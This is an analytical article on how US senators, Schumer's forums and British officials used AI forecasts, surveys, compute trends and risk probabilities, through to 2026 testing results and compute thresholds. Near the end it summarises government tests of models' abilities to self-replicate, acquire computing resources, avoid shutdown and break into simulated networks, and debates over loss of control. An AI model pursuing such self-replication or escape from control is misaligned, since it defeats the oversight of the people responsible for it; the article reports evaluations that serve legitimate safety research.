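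Marcus gave the only dates for advanced AI, and he offered them as guesses. He said nobody knew whether AI would take 10 years or 100 to replace most jobs. His guess for general AI was "maybe let's say it's 50 years", while Metaculus's forecast that spring was 2031. When Blumenthal asked about AI that could improve itself, Marcus said it might take two years or 20.

Jon Ossoff, a Democrat from Georgia, asked Altman how to define which systems a law should cover. Altman said the easiest way would be to require a licence for any model above a threshold of compute, though the threshold would have to change as developers found more efficient algorithms. He would have preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, such as help to create new biological agents. He gave no figure for the compute threshold and cited no measurements. Epoch later estimated that algorithms become three times as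 efficient each year. At that rate, two years after a law set a threshold, a developer could match a model at that threshold with a ninth of the compute.

Christina Montgomery of IBM, the third witness, wanted rules for particular uses of AI. She cited the fewest numbers, mostly about her company's training courses. Hawley told her that IBM might lay off 7,800 people because of AI.

Marcus, who had signed the pause letter, also vouched for Altman. He told the senators that Altman's sincerity about his fears was physically apparent to someone sitting next to him, in a way that television did not convey. A survey of anonymous researchers could not have given the senators this kind of evidence of sincerity.

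### The witnesses' timelines

The second hearing had more numbers about danger, all of them personal estimates. The U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), the official record, covers testimony by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic; Yoshua Bengio, a deep-learning pioneer; and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who studies how people could keep control of advanced AI.

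Amodei's estimate came closest to a forecast based on data. Anthropic had spent six months working with biosecurity specialists to find out whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon. Some of the necessary steps involve knowledge that is not in textbooks or on Google, and Amodei said that current systems could supply part of it, "albeit incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating to the systems he expected in two to three years, he saw a substantial risk that they would supply all the missing pieces. At the end of the hearing he dated this risk to 2025 and 2026, with "maybe even some chance of 2024". He thought dangers from AI acting on its own would take longer, though perhaps not much longer.

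An extrapolation like this needs at least two measurements and a reason to expect the trend to continue. Amodei described the method but gave the senators no scores, so they had to trust him, and he ran a company that sold the technology. His dates have held up fairly well. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would give meaningful help to people trying to make such weapons. But Anthropic was judging its own forecast, and failing to rule out a risk is weaker evidence than showing that the model could give such help.

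Bengio said that he and many other leading researchers had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now believed it could arrive "within a few years or decades". He was most worried that it might arrive in "say, 5 years". *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023) gives the claim more authority by including Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with him, among those who had revised their estimates.

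The survey results available in July 2023 would not have helped Yoshua Bengio argue that human-level AI could come sooner than expected, because AI Impacts' date for human-level machine intelligence had barely moved since 2016. The dates on Metaculus, a forecasting website, had come much closer and would have supported him better. But a senator had more reason to listen to a Turing Award winner explaining why he had changed his mind than to the site's users.

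Bengio also said that by his calculations good regulation could cut the probability of a rogue AI "by maybe a factor of 100". He didn't give the starting probability, and nobody asked him for it. If it was 10 per cent, regulation would cut it to 0.1 per cent, and if it was 1 per cent, to 0.01 per cent. Either would be an excellent result, but a government weighing the cost of regulation would want to know which to expect.

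Russell put the cash value of general AI at $14 quadrillion or more, over a hundred times the world's yearly economic output, to explain why companies would keep pursuing it. He also said, without naming a source, that he had seen numbers showing about $10 billion a month going into start-ups working on general AI, roughly ten times the budget of the National Science Foundation.

He was more useful on what a good risk estimate requires. He said nuclear regulators once accepted a major core accident every 10,000 years, then every million years, and now every 10 million, and designers had to show that a plant met the standard. They could do this because they understood the materials and the designs. He said understanding of AI systems was in "the infant stages".

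| Hearing | Claim | Speaker | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 May | A third of US newspapers gone in two decades, by 2025 | Klobuchar | Northwestern University study |
| 16 May | About 50 websites written by bots | Marcus | NewsGuard |
| 16 May | General AI in perhaps 50 years | Marcus | Own guess |
| 16 May | Self-improving AI in 2 years or 20 | Marcus | Own guess |
| 25 July | Kenyan contractors on ChatGPT earned $1.46 to $3.74 an hour | Hawley | Wall Street Journal |
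| 25 July | AI could enable biological attacks in 2 to 3 years | Amodei | Extrapolation from Anthropic's tests |
| 25 July | Human-level AI in a few years or a couple of decades | Bengio | Own judgement |
| 25 July | Regulation could make rogue AI 100 times less likely | Bengio | Own calculation |
| 25 July | General AI worth at least $14 quadrillion | Russell | Own estimate |

The personal estimates were the ones senators repeated. Blumenthal, who had read the written statements, said in his opening remarks that several witnesses "put the timeline at 2 years" for the worst biological dangers. He added that it might be shorter because there were more and faster chips and better algorithms. He used none of the growth rates that Epoch had published by then for compute, chips and algorithms. When Russell described spending three years negotiating with a social media company for its data, Klobuchar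 said it didn't sound as if there were three years to spare on AI.

Blumenthal changed the timeline when he repeated it later in the hearing, saying that all three witnesses agreed superhuman AI was "perhaps just a couple of years away". None of them had said so. Amodei's estimate of two to three years was for AI helping with biological weapons, which a system could do while being worse than people at most things. Bengio politely corrected Blumenthal, saying there was "a lot of uncertainty" and that superhuman AI could take a couple of decades.

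Blumenthal had also said in his opening remarks that he had concluded the country needed a new AI agency, and the witnesses' dates then added urgency. This looks like symbolic use of their forecasts, although the first hearing may have helped him reach that conclusion. Amodei used his own estimate more practically. He told Hawley that moving chip production to the United States would take five to seven years, which would be too late for dangers two or three years away.

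### Seventeen people and thirty seconds each

Chuck Schumer's eighth closed forum, on the morning of 6 December, was about "doomsday scenarios". In his prepared remarks, *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (2023), he promised a discussion in "concrete and sober terms" and asked the guests to avoid comparing AI to fire, electricity or nuclear power. The question people remember from the session is not in those remarks.

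According to *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023), Schumer gave each of the 17 participants up to thirty seconds to state their p(doom) and "p(hope)" for artificial general intelligence. Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* quotes an unnamed participant who called it "kind of surreal" and said the answers varied widely or people declined to give one. Schumer confirmed to Axios that the subject had come up but wouldn't give his own number.

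Three participants described their answers to Miller. Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put his somewhere in the double digits and thought it pointless to be more exact. He found the odds of a coin flip (50 per cent), two heads in a row (25 per cent) and Russian roulette (about 17 per cent) all unacceptable. Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, gave no figure but put the risk in the same range as other hypothetical and unproven ones, such as physicists accidentally making a black hole. Russell rejected the question, saying the threat was "not a probability, it's a decision problem" because the people in the room were helping to decide the outcome.

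Russell's objection is a good one if the question is what will happen. But deciding how much to spend on preventing something requires some idea of how likely it is without the spending. Bengio had reasoned this way in July, when he compared the risk with and without regulation.

It was also unclear what the number referred to. As participants and reporters described it, the question set no deadline, did not define doom, and did not say whether to assume that someone builds general AI. A participant who saw a 50 per cent chance of general AI this century, and a 20 per cent chance of disaster if it arrived, could truthfully answer 20 per cent with that assumption or 10 per cent without it. AI Impacts, by contrast, put its questions in writing, and its respondents answered in private.

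Answering aloud seems to have led people to give numbers that showed which side they were on. Russell told Miller that several people had said zero, and that they were almost exactly the people with a financial interest in AI. His is the only published account of who said what, and he has campaigned on the subject for years. It is also unclear whom he meant, since OpenAI and Anthropic both had staff in the room and the heads of both companies had signed the extinction statement in May. Interests can also push estimates up, since Bourgon's institute exists because of the danger he was estimating. Zero is a strange answer from anyone who has thought about probability, because it means that no evidence could change their mind. However, many of AI Impacts' respondents also put the worst outcome at zero, and they were not answering in front of senators.

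The discussion then moved away from the probabilities. Participants argued about whether general AI was the right catastrophe to worry about, or whether discrimination and disinformation could become as bad. They also argued about whether companies were spreading alarm to get rules that would shut out smaller competitors. Attendees told Miller that participants quickly rejected this idea. Bourgon was pleased simply that Schumer had asked the question and that a Senate forum was taking the subject seriously.

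### The statements they had written beforehand

The U.S. Senate's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* lists statements by at least 15 of the 17 participants. Bourgon made the most extreme claim, writing in *Written statement* (2023) that human extinction is "the most likely outcome" if developers build smarter-than-human AI before anyone solves alignment, the problem of making an AI system want what people want. He gave no probability and cited no survey.

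Bourgon did not cite the AI Impacts survey, although AI Impacts was based at his own institute. The survey would have weakened his case. Its medians of 5 and 10 per cent were far below "most likely", though it did not ask people to assume that alignment would remain unsolved. Bourgon also wrote that a "growing number" of researchers thought human-level AI increasingly likely within a decade, while the 2022 survey's date was about 2060. To make his case, he argued that humans have driven other species extinct without any hostility towards them, that AI quickly passes human ability at each task it learns, and that nobody understands how the new systems work inside. He quoted Hinton twice in support. He also wanted the government to keep a registry of advanced chips, because computing power was driving progress, and again he gave no figures.

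The briefing Omaar submitted for the forum (Omaar, 2023) cited a different survey, in which Sam Clarke and colleagues asked researchers which accounts of an AI catastrophe they found most plausible. Omaar quoted the team's remark that it was "no longer clear" which ones experts favoured. She used the survey to show that the people who were worried had not settled on what they were worried about. That is a fair complaint, and an average probability hides the disagreement, because people who give the same 10 per cent may have quite different disasters in mind.

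Omaar's main comparison was with the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. Before it started running, newspapers reported fears that it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists could answer that cosmic rays had been hitting the Earth with greater energy for billions of years without destroying it. Nobody has equivalent evidence about machines more intelligent than people. Omaar still wanted policymakers to prepare for the risk. Since they could not tell which experts were right, she proposed an institute that would define general AI, design tests for it and raise the alarm if anyone built it. The institute would have produced the kind of trend data that the debate lacked.

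Other participants wrote with as much confidence but took opposite positions. The first heading of *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023) refers to "vastly overhyped fears of catastrophe". Ng, a well-known AI teacher and founder of AI companies, was one of the attendees with a financial stake in the industry. *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023) opens with the fact that GPT-2, the most advanced model in 2019, "could not reliably count to ten". This is a crude measure of progress, but a senator who had used ChatGPT could compare the two models.

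### What Schumer made of it

After the session, Schumer told Axios that some participants he had expected to be concerned about catastrophe were not so alarmed. The Washington Examiner's *'Doomsday' artificial intelligence* reports that he told the press the panel took a calmer approach than other experts who had spoken out. Much of this follows from the guest list, which included an investor from Andreessen Horowitz and the head of Boston Dynamics as well as Bengio and Russell. By choosing the 17 participants, Schumer's office also roughly determined the range of answers it would get.

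*Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (2023) lists four points on which Schumer thought everyone could agree. The first three were that AI has both good and bad uses, that competition among open-source developers could improve safety, and that the government must set rules to stop unscrupulous companies from cutting corners. The fourth was that alignment research is "key to decreasing existential risk" and that the federal government should help make it happen quickly. He accepted that the risk existed but did not say how large it was, and none of the points depends on the numbers he had asked for that morning.

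After the afternoon forum, on national security, Schumer said there was agreement that the country must invest more in AI for defence, and Alex Karp, the head of the defence contractor Palantir, told Axios that AI should get 1 per cent of the Pentagon's budget. There was no comparable figure for catastrophic risk. Mike Rounds, a Republican co-host, said the group had five or six bills in mind but would not name them, preferring to let committees take them up. Fortune (2023) called the forums a rare case of bipartisan agreement, but reported Schumer's view that a comprehensive law would be "exceedingly ambitious".

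In May 2024 Schumer, Rounds and the other two hosts published a roadmap for AI legislation. They noted that people disagreed on what general AI was, and asked Senate committees to work out with experts how likely it was to be developed and how large its risks would be.

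## The British summit papers of October 2023 and the reports that followed

British officials used numbers from Epoch, AI Impacts and Metaculus in the papers they published in late October 2023, a few days before the Bletchley summit. They left out the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, although its results had been public since July. American senators had made almost no use of numbers from any of the four.

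The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology produced the main paper, *Frontier AI*, which covers what the most capable systems could do, how they might improve and what could go wrong. The Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on scientific evidence, wrote the annex, *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*. Neither paper is a statement of policy. The department relied heavily on the numbers, while the science office warned readers not to expect much of them.

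### Epoch's growth rates

Nearly every growth rate in the discussion paper comes from work by Epoch or its staff, which is cited in only about ten of the paper's 279 footnotes.

The paper's most striking figure is that training compute had grown by a factor of 55 million in a decade, which is nearly sixfold a year, or a doubling every 4.7 months. But Sevilla and colleagues, whose study the footnote cites, found a doubling time of 5.7 months for most systems, which gives only about 2.2 million-fold growth in ten years. In the next footnote, spending on compute triples each year and the price of compute falls by about 30 per cent, which gives 4.3-fold growth a year (3 ÷ 0.7), or 2.1 million-fold in ten years. The 55 million figure is therefore about 25 times larger than the paper's own rates imply.

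Officials probably got 55 million by comparing two models instead of following the trend line. AlexNet used about 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP in 2012, and Epoch estimates that GPT-4 used roughly 2 × 10^25, which is 43 million times as much. A slightly different estimate for either model would give 55 million. The comparison is legitimate, but it measures growth up to the largest known model, not the usual pace of growth. It also depends on the GPT-4 estimate, which Epoch now labels "speculative". "A few million-fold" would have been safer.

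The estimate of algorithmic progress was too cautious. Officials wrote that better algorithms had halved the compute needed for both vision and language models roughly every year. For vision, that falls between the halving times of 16 months that Hernandez and Brown had found and nine months that Erdil and Besiroglu had found. For language, the only support was an Epoch analysis that the footnote lists as "forthcoming", which readers could not yet check. The analysis, published in 2024, found a halving time of eight months. Over five years, halving every year cuts the compute needed 32-fold, while halving every eight months cuts it about 180-fold.

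Officials also wrote that training data was growing by more than 50 per cent a year. This fits Villalobos and colleagues' estimate of a doubling every 16 months, or 68 per cent a year. But the two government papers took different deadlines from that study. The discussion paper warned that sustaining the growth past 2030 would require more data than is readily available on the internet. Annex A repeated the projection that demand for high-quality text would exceed supply by 2026. The study supports both dates because it had separate projections for ordinary and high-quality text, but neither government paper explained the difference. Epoch's 2024 revision of the study put the central date at 2028.

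One footnote miscalculates how expensive the trend would become. It takes a reported compute cost of $50 million for GPT-4, triples it every year for seven years and arrives at $150 billion. The correct total is about $109 billion, because tripling seven times multiplies a number by 2,187. An earlier footnote reports Sam Altman's remark that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, and starting from $100 million gives about $219 billion. The conclusion that developers could not sustain such growth for long without new approaches holds for all three totals.

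Officials also took two charts from Epoch. One is a timeline of AI achievements from April 2022 to August 2023, including a passing score on the American medical licensing exam. The other shows the training compute of OpenAI's GPT models rising exponentially from 2018 to 2023. A note to the second chart gives its unit as operations per second, a measure of computer speed, but the chart shows total operations. A third chart, by David Owen, whom Epoch hired in 2023, plots scores on broad tests against training compute.

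Officials used Owen's chart to link more compute to more capable AI. They wrote that average scores rise fairly predictably with compute, but that nobody could reliably predict which particular abilities a larger model would gain. An average score is weak evidence of whether a model can help someone make a weapon. Officials therefore used compute data as evidence that AI was advancing fast, but not that it was becoming dangerous.

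The summit papers predicted that rapid progress would continue for several years, on the grounds that it came from several sources at once (spending, chips, algorithms and improvements made after training), so a limit on one would not stop the others. The prediction has held, and so has the reasoning, since later gains came increasingly from new training methods.

Epoch AI reported that it had supported the department's work in 2023 through "consultations and collaborations". The footnotes are consistent with this, since they cite two studies that were not yet public, and officials probably learned of these from the researchers. This is better evidence of influence than anything in the Senate record, because officials who only want support for a fixed position seldom look for unpublished estimates of algorithmic progress. Still, the department's officials used the figures to describe growth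 that most delegates already accepted.

### Dates from surveys, names for the danger

The discussion paper is much more guarded about when human-level AI might arrive. It states that, in some surveys of machine-learning researchers, the median respondent gave human-level machine intelligence a greater than 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2035, but notes that the surveys have critics. A footnote cites AI Impacts' surveys of 2016 and 2022 and the survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, and gives the 2022 response rate as only 17 per cent.

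This is close to the weakest claim those surveys could support. AI Impacts' own headline figure was an even chance by around 2060, but the earlier date is more useful for planning against a risk, because a one-in-ten chance within 12 years is reason enough to start preparing. The discussion paper also says that several leading companies believed they might succeed within the decade, and that forecasts based on trends in computing costs sometimes gave the same 10 per cent chance by 2035.

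Officials balanced this with the statement that "many, if not most, other researchers" did not expect AI to match people within twenty years. They cited thin evidence for it, an article by Gary Marcus and the survey in which Julian Michael and colleagues asked language researchers whether they agreed with various statements. AI Impacts' date of around 2060 would have been better evidence for the sceptical side than either.

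Officials also cited Patrick Levermore's scoring of the 2016 survey as evidence that AI had "greatly surpassed expert predictions in many domains" and fallen short in others. The second claim is fair, but "greatly" overstates Levermore's finding that AI had managed ten of the listed tasks when the forecasts implied about nine.

The discussion paper leaves out the best-known number in the public debate, "half of AI researchers", which came from the 2022 survey's question about extinction. It describes the likelihood of losing control of AI as controversial, with many experts thinking it very low and many others considering a permanent and catastrophic loss of control "a real possibility". In the footnote for the second group, officials cited Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whom they called the two most highly cited computer scientists of all time, and the extinction statement, signed by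 the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic and over 100 AI professors. The footnote contains no survey. Another refers readers to Bengio's testimony to the Senate that July.

Bengio was also one of eight outside experts who commented on the draft, along with Paul Christiano, who had co-founded AI Impacts, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI. Their views differed so much that any single percentage would have started an argument. Officials also didn't need one, because they concluded that the risks required further research "regardless of likelihood".

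That reasoning works for research, which is cheap compared with the harm it might prevent, so even a small chance of catastrophe justifies it. It works much less well for expensive measures. A minister deciding whether to delay large models or require licences for them has to weigh a definite cost against a risk, and the discussion paper gives no indication of how large that risk is.

### "A limited tool"

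The Government Office for Science consulted more than 50 experts between April and September 2023. Its acknowledgements name Hinton, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and academics such as Michael Wooldridge of Oxford. In Annex A, the UK government calls quantitative forecasting "a limited tool". Forecasts must make assumptions about the future, they often draw on a narrow pool of expertise, and they both underestimate and overestimate technology. The office says a forecast may miss, for example, the effect of combining several AI systems, new laws, or whether the public accepts the technology.

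Two of the forecasts it cited show why it was wary. Both were carefully made, but they differed so much that a minister could hardly act on both at once. Tom Davidson used a model of how compute drives AI progress to explore how quickly AI might go from doing a modest share of human work to doing all of it. Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders put the chance of transformative general AI by 2043 at under 1 per cent.

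The office had similar doubts about surveys. It listed polls of AI experts going back to 1973 and warned of small samples, poor design, selection bias and definitions that differ too much to compare, citing Melanie Mitchell's critique of the extinction estimate attributed to half of AI researchers. It cited the critique again in its section on existential risk, as a source for calls on governments to make the danger a global priority, although the article disputes the best-known evidence for that danger. The estimate appears in the British summit papers only in the article's title.

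Annex A still gives dates for human-level AI. Surveys from 2011 to 2022 gave years between 2040 and 2068 for an even chance of its arrival. Estimates from the office's own experts ranged "from 2025 to 2070 to never", and several people at leading AI companies thought some form of general AI was possible within five to ten years. The office acknowledged that this was not a representative sample, and that many of those predicting an early arrival had a commercial interest in it.

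After warning that definitions differ, the office added that some prediction platforms expected general AI "much sooner" than the surveys did, citing Metaculus. The page it cited is for the first *weakly* general AI, which sets a much lower bar. That spring, Metaculus's forecast for general AI proper was 2031, about six years later than its forecast for the weak version. This is still much earlier than the surveys' dates, so the office's point stands, but it compared forecasts of two different things.

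The office argues more convincingly that the date when general AI arrives may not matter much. A model could be dangerous at one task while performing worse than people at most others, so officials would do better to watch for particular abilities than to wait for general AI. The government later took a similar approach in its testing programme.

Annex A presents five scenarios for 2030 rather than forecasts. The office developed them with over 30 experts and gave no probabilities for any of them. In one, open-source developers combine AI systems into highly autonomous agents, and malicious users exploit them. In another, a company launches something it calls general AI, and nobody can be sure that the safety tests are meaningful. In the last, "AI disappoints," systems still struggle with multi-step tasks in 2030, and investors have turned to fusion energy and quantum computing.

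Scenarios help people prepare for several futures and avoid the false precision of a single date, but nobody can score them for accuracy. By late 2026 AI agents were often finishing software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, so "AI disappoints" had already failed as a description of 2030. The office had not given that scenario a probability, so its failure is not evidence of good or bad judgement.

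### What the yardstick does to 5 per cent

Annex A ends with a probability yardstick, a scale that British intelligence analysts use to give words such as "unlikely" a fixed meaning. A "remote chance" is 0 to 5 per cent, "highly unlikely" is 10 to 20, "unlikely" is 25 to 35, "realistic possibility" is 40 to 50, "likely or probable" is 55 to 75, "highly likely" is 80 to 90 and "almost certain" is 95 to 100. There are gaps between the bands, so a probability of 7 per cent, for example, falls outside all of them.

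The summary of Annex A states that many experts see an existential threat from AI as "highly unlikely". On the yardstick at the back of the paper, that phrase means 10 to 20 per cent. This is two to four times the 5 per cent median in most of AI Impacts' extinction questions, a figure the office had avoided because it distrusted numbers. The office presumably meant something lower than 10 per cent, since the main text describes the risk as having "very low likelihood", which isn't a phrase on the yardstick. But the same summary uses other phrases from the yardstick, so readers had good reason to apply it here too.

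The same scale gives odd results for the estimates that were available in October 2023:

| Estimate | Probability | On the yardstick |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters: extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% | Remote chance |
| Tournament's AI specialists: the same | 3% | Remote chance |
| AI Impacts 2022, median: extinction or similar from AI advances | 5% | Remote chance |
| AI Impacts 2022, median: the same from loss of control | 10% | Highly unlikely |
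| AI Impacts 2022, mean: extinction or similar from AI advances | 15.7% | Highly unlikely |
| AI Impacts 2022, mean: the same from loss of control | 20.5% | Falls in a gap |

The yardstick hides an eightfold disagreement between the superforecasters and the tournament's AI specialists, because both groups' estimates fall in the same band. It puts the two survey medians in different bands, although the difference between them is probably an effect of wording.

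It also takes no account of how bad the event would be. Calling something a remote chance usually tells people not to worry about it, yet even the superforecasters' figure implies an expected toll of tens of millions of deaths. The government already had a more suitable scale in its National Risk Register, published that August, which sorts risks by both likelihood and impact and has three bands below 5 per cent, though it covers only the next few years.

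The same problem with wording arose in a House of Lords inquiry into large language models, to which Epoch AI submitted evidence. In their February 2024 report, the peers judged it almost certain that existential risks would not materialise within three years, and highly likely that they would not within ten. They meant this to be reassuring, but if they used "highly likely" as intelligence analysts do, they left a 10 to 20 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe within a decade, which is far more alarming than anything in the survey.

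The Competition and Markets Authority, Britain's competition regulator, treated rising compute as a question about markets. It published its review of foundation models in September 2023, a month before the summit papers, and the department borrowed the review's diagram of how companies develop and sell these models. The department also cited the regulator when it said that pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, uses the vast majority of a model's compute. The discussion paper's section on market power describes the upfront costs as a barrier to smaller firms. Growth in compute could therefore support concern about monopoly as easily as concern about safety, and a reader who thought the risk of extinction absurd could still take that growth seriously.

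### The International AI Safety Report

At Bletchley, governments commissioned what became the main international scientific report on advanced AI and made Bengio its chair. He had testified to the US Senate just over three months earlier and had since reviewed the British paper. An interim version of the report came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

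The early editions continued the discussion paper's practice with better figures. The interim report estimated that training compute was growing about fourfold a year and training data 2.5-fold, and that better algorithms brought a yearly gain of between 1.5-fold and threefold. These yearly rates replaced the 55-million-fold comparison and are harder to distort by choosing a convenient starting model. The 2025 edition projected that, if trends continued, developers would be training models with about 100 times the compute of the largest 2023 model by the end of 2026, and with 10,000 times as much by 2030.

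By Epoch's estimate of GPT-4's training compute, 100 times as much would be 2 × 10^27 FLOP. In December 2026 Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote that the company had trained most of the models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10^26 FLOP. That is at most about five times the GPT-4 estimate. Other companies may have come closer to 100 times, but the compute used in the largest training run had become a worse guide to the state of the art than it was in 2023.

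The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes the latest advances in mathematics, coding and autonomous work more to new training methods than to larger models, according to the law firm Trowers & Hamlins. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* also summarises the report's finding that computing power has grown exponentially since 2012, the year of AlexNet.

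The 2026 edition also added forecasts. According to Trowers & Hamlins, its scenarios and forecasts draw on new research by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the Forecasting Research Institute, whose tournament British officials had passed over in 2023. The Australian Government's *International AI safety report 2026* explains that progress to 2030 could slow or plateau as well as continue. Forecasting had therefore returned to official use beside scenarios, much as the Government Office for Science had recommended when it wrote that numbers work better alongside qualitative judgement.

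No edition adopted a probability of catastrophe as its own. On loss of control, the 2025 edition reported that some experts think it implausible, some think it likely, and others think it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 100 specialists and involved over 30 countries and international organisations. Its contributors include Hinton and Stuart Russell, but also Narayanan and Thomas Dietterich, who had refused to take part in AI Impacts' survey because he disliked its premise. A group this varied can agree on how much compute has grown, but it is hard to imagine it agreeing on a probability of catastrophe, so the reports describe that risk in words.

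### Time horizons become official evidence

The British government set up a testing body, now called the AI Security Institute, in November 2023. For two years, according to the institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, it shared results mainly inside government and with AI companies. In December 2025 it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on tests of more than 30 models.

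The UK government's press release on the Frontier AI Trends Report, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, offers "hard numbers" for a discussion "often driven by speculation". It also says that the results are neither a prediction nor an assessment of real-world risk. The government's *Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* (2025) adds that the results will inform policy and day-to-day dealings with AI companies.

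The figures come from tests the institute ran itself, so they are easier to trust than a compute estimate for a model whose maker discloses nothing. In late 2023 the best models almost never completed software tasks that would take a human expert an hour, but by mid-2025 they completed over 40 per cent of them. Success on cyber tasks suited to someone early in their career rose from under 9 per cent to 50 per cent. Models also beat biologists with doctorates on open-ended biology questions. Outsiders can't repeat all the tests, though, because the institute withholds the details of its most sensitive tasks and doesn't name the models.

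Its best-known figure uses a method from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an American non-profit that tests AI systems. METR had already appeared in the 2023 discussion paper under its earlier name, ARC Evals, as a source on whether AI agents could copy themselves. It published its time-horizon method in March 2025. Researchers first record how long skilled people take over each of a set of tasks, then see which tasks a model completes. They fit a curve that relates success to the length of the task:

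chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a 50 per cent chance of success. If h is 60 minutes and k is 1, the model succeeds on a 15-minute task 80 per cent of the time. Its horizon is therefore 60 minutes at 50 per cent reliability but 15 minutes at 80 per cent. Reports that quote a horizon without its reliability can easily be wrong by a factor of four or more.

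A time horizon is much more useful to a minister than a FLOP total because it measures what AI can do in familiar units. The 2026 International AI Safety Report used this measure, stating that AI agents could reliably complete software tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before.

In December 2025 the institute estimated that the horizon for cyber tasks was doubling roughly every eight months, and called this an upper bound on the doubling time. By February 2026 its internal estimate was 4.7 months. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had beaten that trend too. A one-hour horizon grows to 2.8 hours in a year if it doubles every eight months, and to 5.9 hours if it doubles every 4.7 months. The institute also calculated a doubling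 time of 4.2 months from METR's results on software. METR's own estimate in November 2026 was about 3.6 months, with public models reaching up to 27 hours on its newer tasks.

So an official number went out of date within about two months of publication, because progress sped up and the institute was running out of hard tests. Its longest cyber task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. Just over a third of the task times come from timing human experts, and the rest are experts' guesses. To keep models comparable, the institute limits how much text each can process on a task, which understates what they can do. Without the limit, success rates are so high that the institute can't calculate a horizon.

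The trend doesn't depend on any one model. When the institute left out each model in turn, the doubling time for the period before Mythos Preview stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The trend is still a line through a few points, like OpenAI's 2018 chart of training compute, and the institute warns that it is neither a prediction nor a fixed law.

The institute also tests whether models can break into simulated company networks step by step. According to the Trends Report, models could increasingly complete the easiest of the first three stages of one network but mostly failed at the other two. In 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish both networks the institute was using at the time. In December the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had compromised a new, harder network in every completed run, though the network had no active defenders and a setup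 error gave the models extra access. It concluded that the results supported OpenAI's own rating of both models as "Critical" for cyber risk. The tests provided direct evidence for a risk judgement, which no survey or compute chart had done in 2023.

The government still uses Epoch's work as evidence. For a Trends Report chart showing that larger models are more persuasive, the UK AI Security Institute used Epoch's compute estimates wherever developers had not disclosed the true figure. To estimate how far open-source models lag behind the best closed ones, it used METR's time horizons, which gave a gap of up to eight months, and a benchmark index from the company Artificial Analysis, which gave four months. The institute also funded Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, which explores why researchers' predictions about automating their own field differ.

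The institute approaches catastrophe much as officials did in 2023. The Trends Report says many experts take seriously the possibility of an irreversible loss of control, and argues that its severity justifies close attention although its likelihood is uncertain. The report also measures abilities that a system would need for this to happen. On 11 tests of self-replication, such as passing the identity checks for a bank account and buying computing power, the best model's success rate was under 5 per cent in early 2023, and two models scored over 60 per cent by summer 2025. Models did worst at the later stages, such as copying themselves onto the new machines and staying there. The institute stresses that the tests are simpler than real self-replication would be, and it has not seen a model attempt any of these steps unprompted.

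The British government is therefore testing much of what the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project identified as the question whose answer would most narrow the disagreement between sceptics and worried participants, which was whether AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But the project calculated that even a clear answer would leave most of that disagreement in place.

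## Compute thresholds in American and European rules

British officials used compute figures to describe how fast AI was growing, while American and European officials wrote compute thresholds into their rules. Developers above a threshold take on extra duties. American and European officials settled their thresholds within about six weeks of the British papers, and the two differ by a factor of ten.

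President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to require companies to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, how they protected their models from theft and what their safety tests found. The requirement covered any model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". Including integer operations stopped developers from avoiding the rule by switching to simpler arithmetic. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower, because these models are much smaller and might help someone design a pathogen. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them. All these thresholds were to apply until the Commerce Department wrote its own definitions.

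Negotiators settled the main terms of the European Union's AI Act in December 2023. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. The model's developer must then test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its number of users. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new law.

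By Epoch's estimate, GPT-4 used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so it was well under the American threshold and over the European one.

### What 10^26 operations costs

Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second. At 30 per cent utilisation, it performs 3 × 10^14. The conversion then takes three steps:

- 10^26 operations ÷ (3 × 10^14 a second) = 3.3 × 10^11 chip-seconds.
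- Dividing by the 86,400 seconds in a day gives about 3.9 million chip-days, which is 154 days for 25,000 chips or 77 days for 50,000.
- Multiplying by 24 gives about 93 million chip-hours. At a rental price of $2 an hour, that costs $185 million, and at $4 an hour it costs $370 million.

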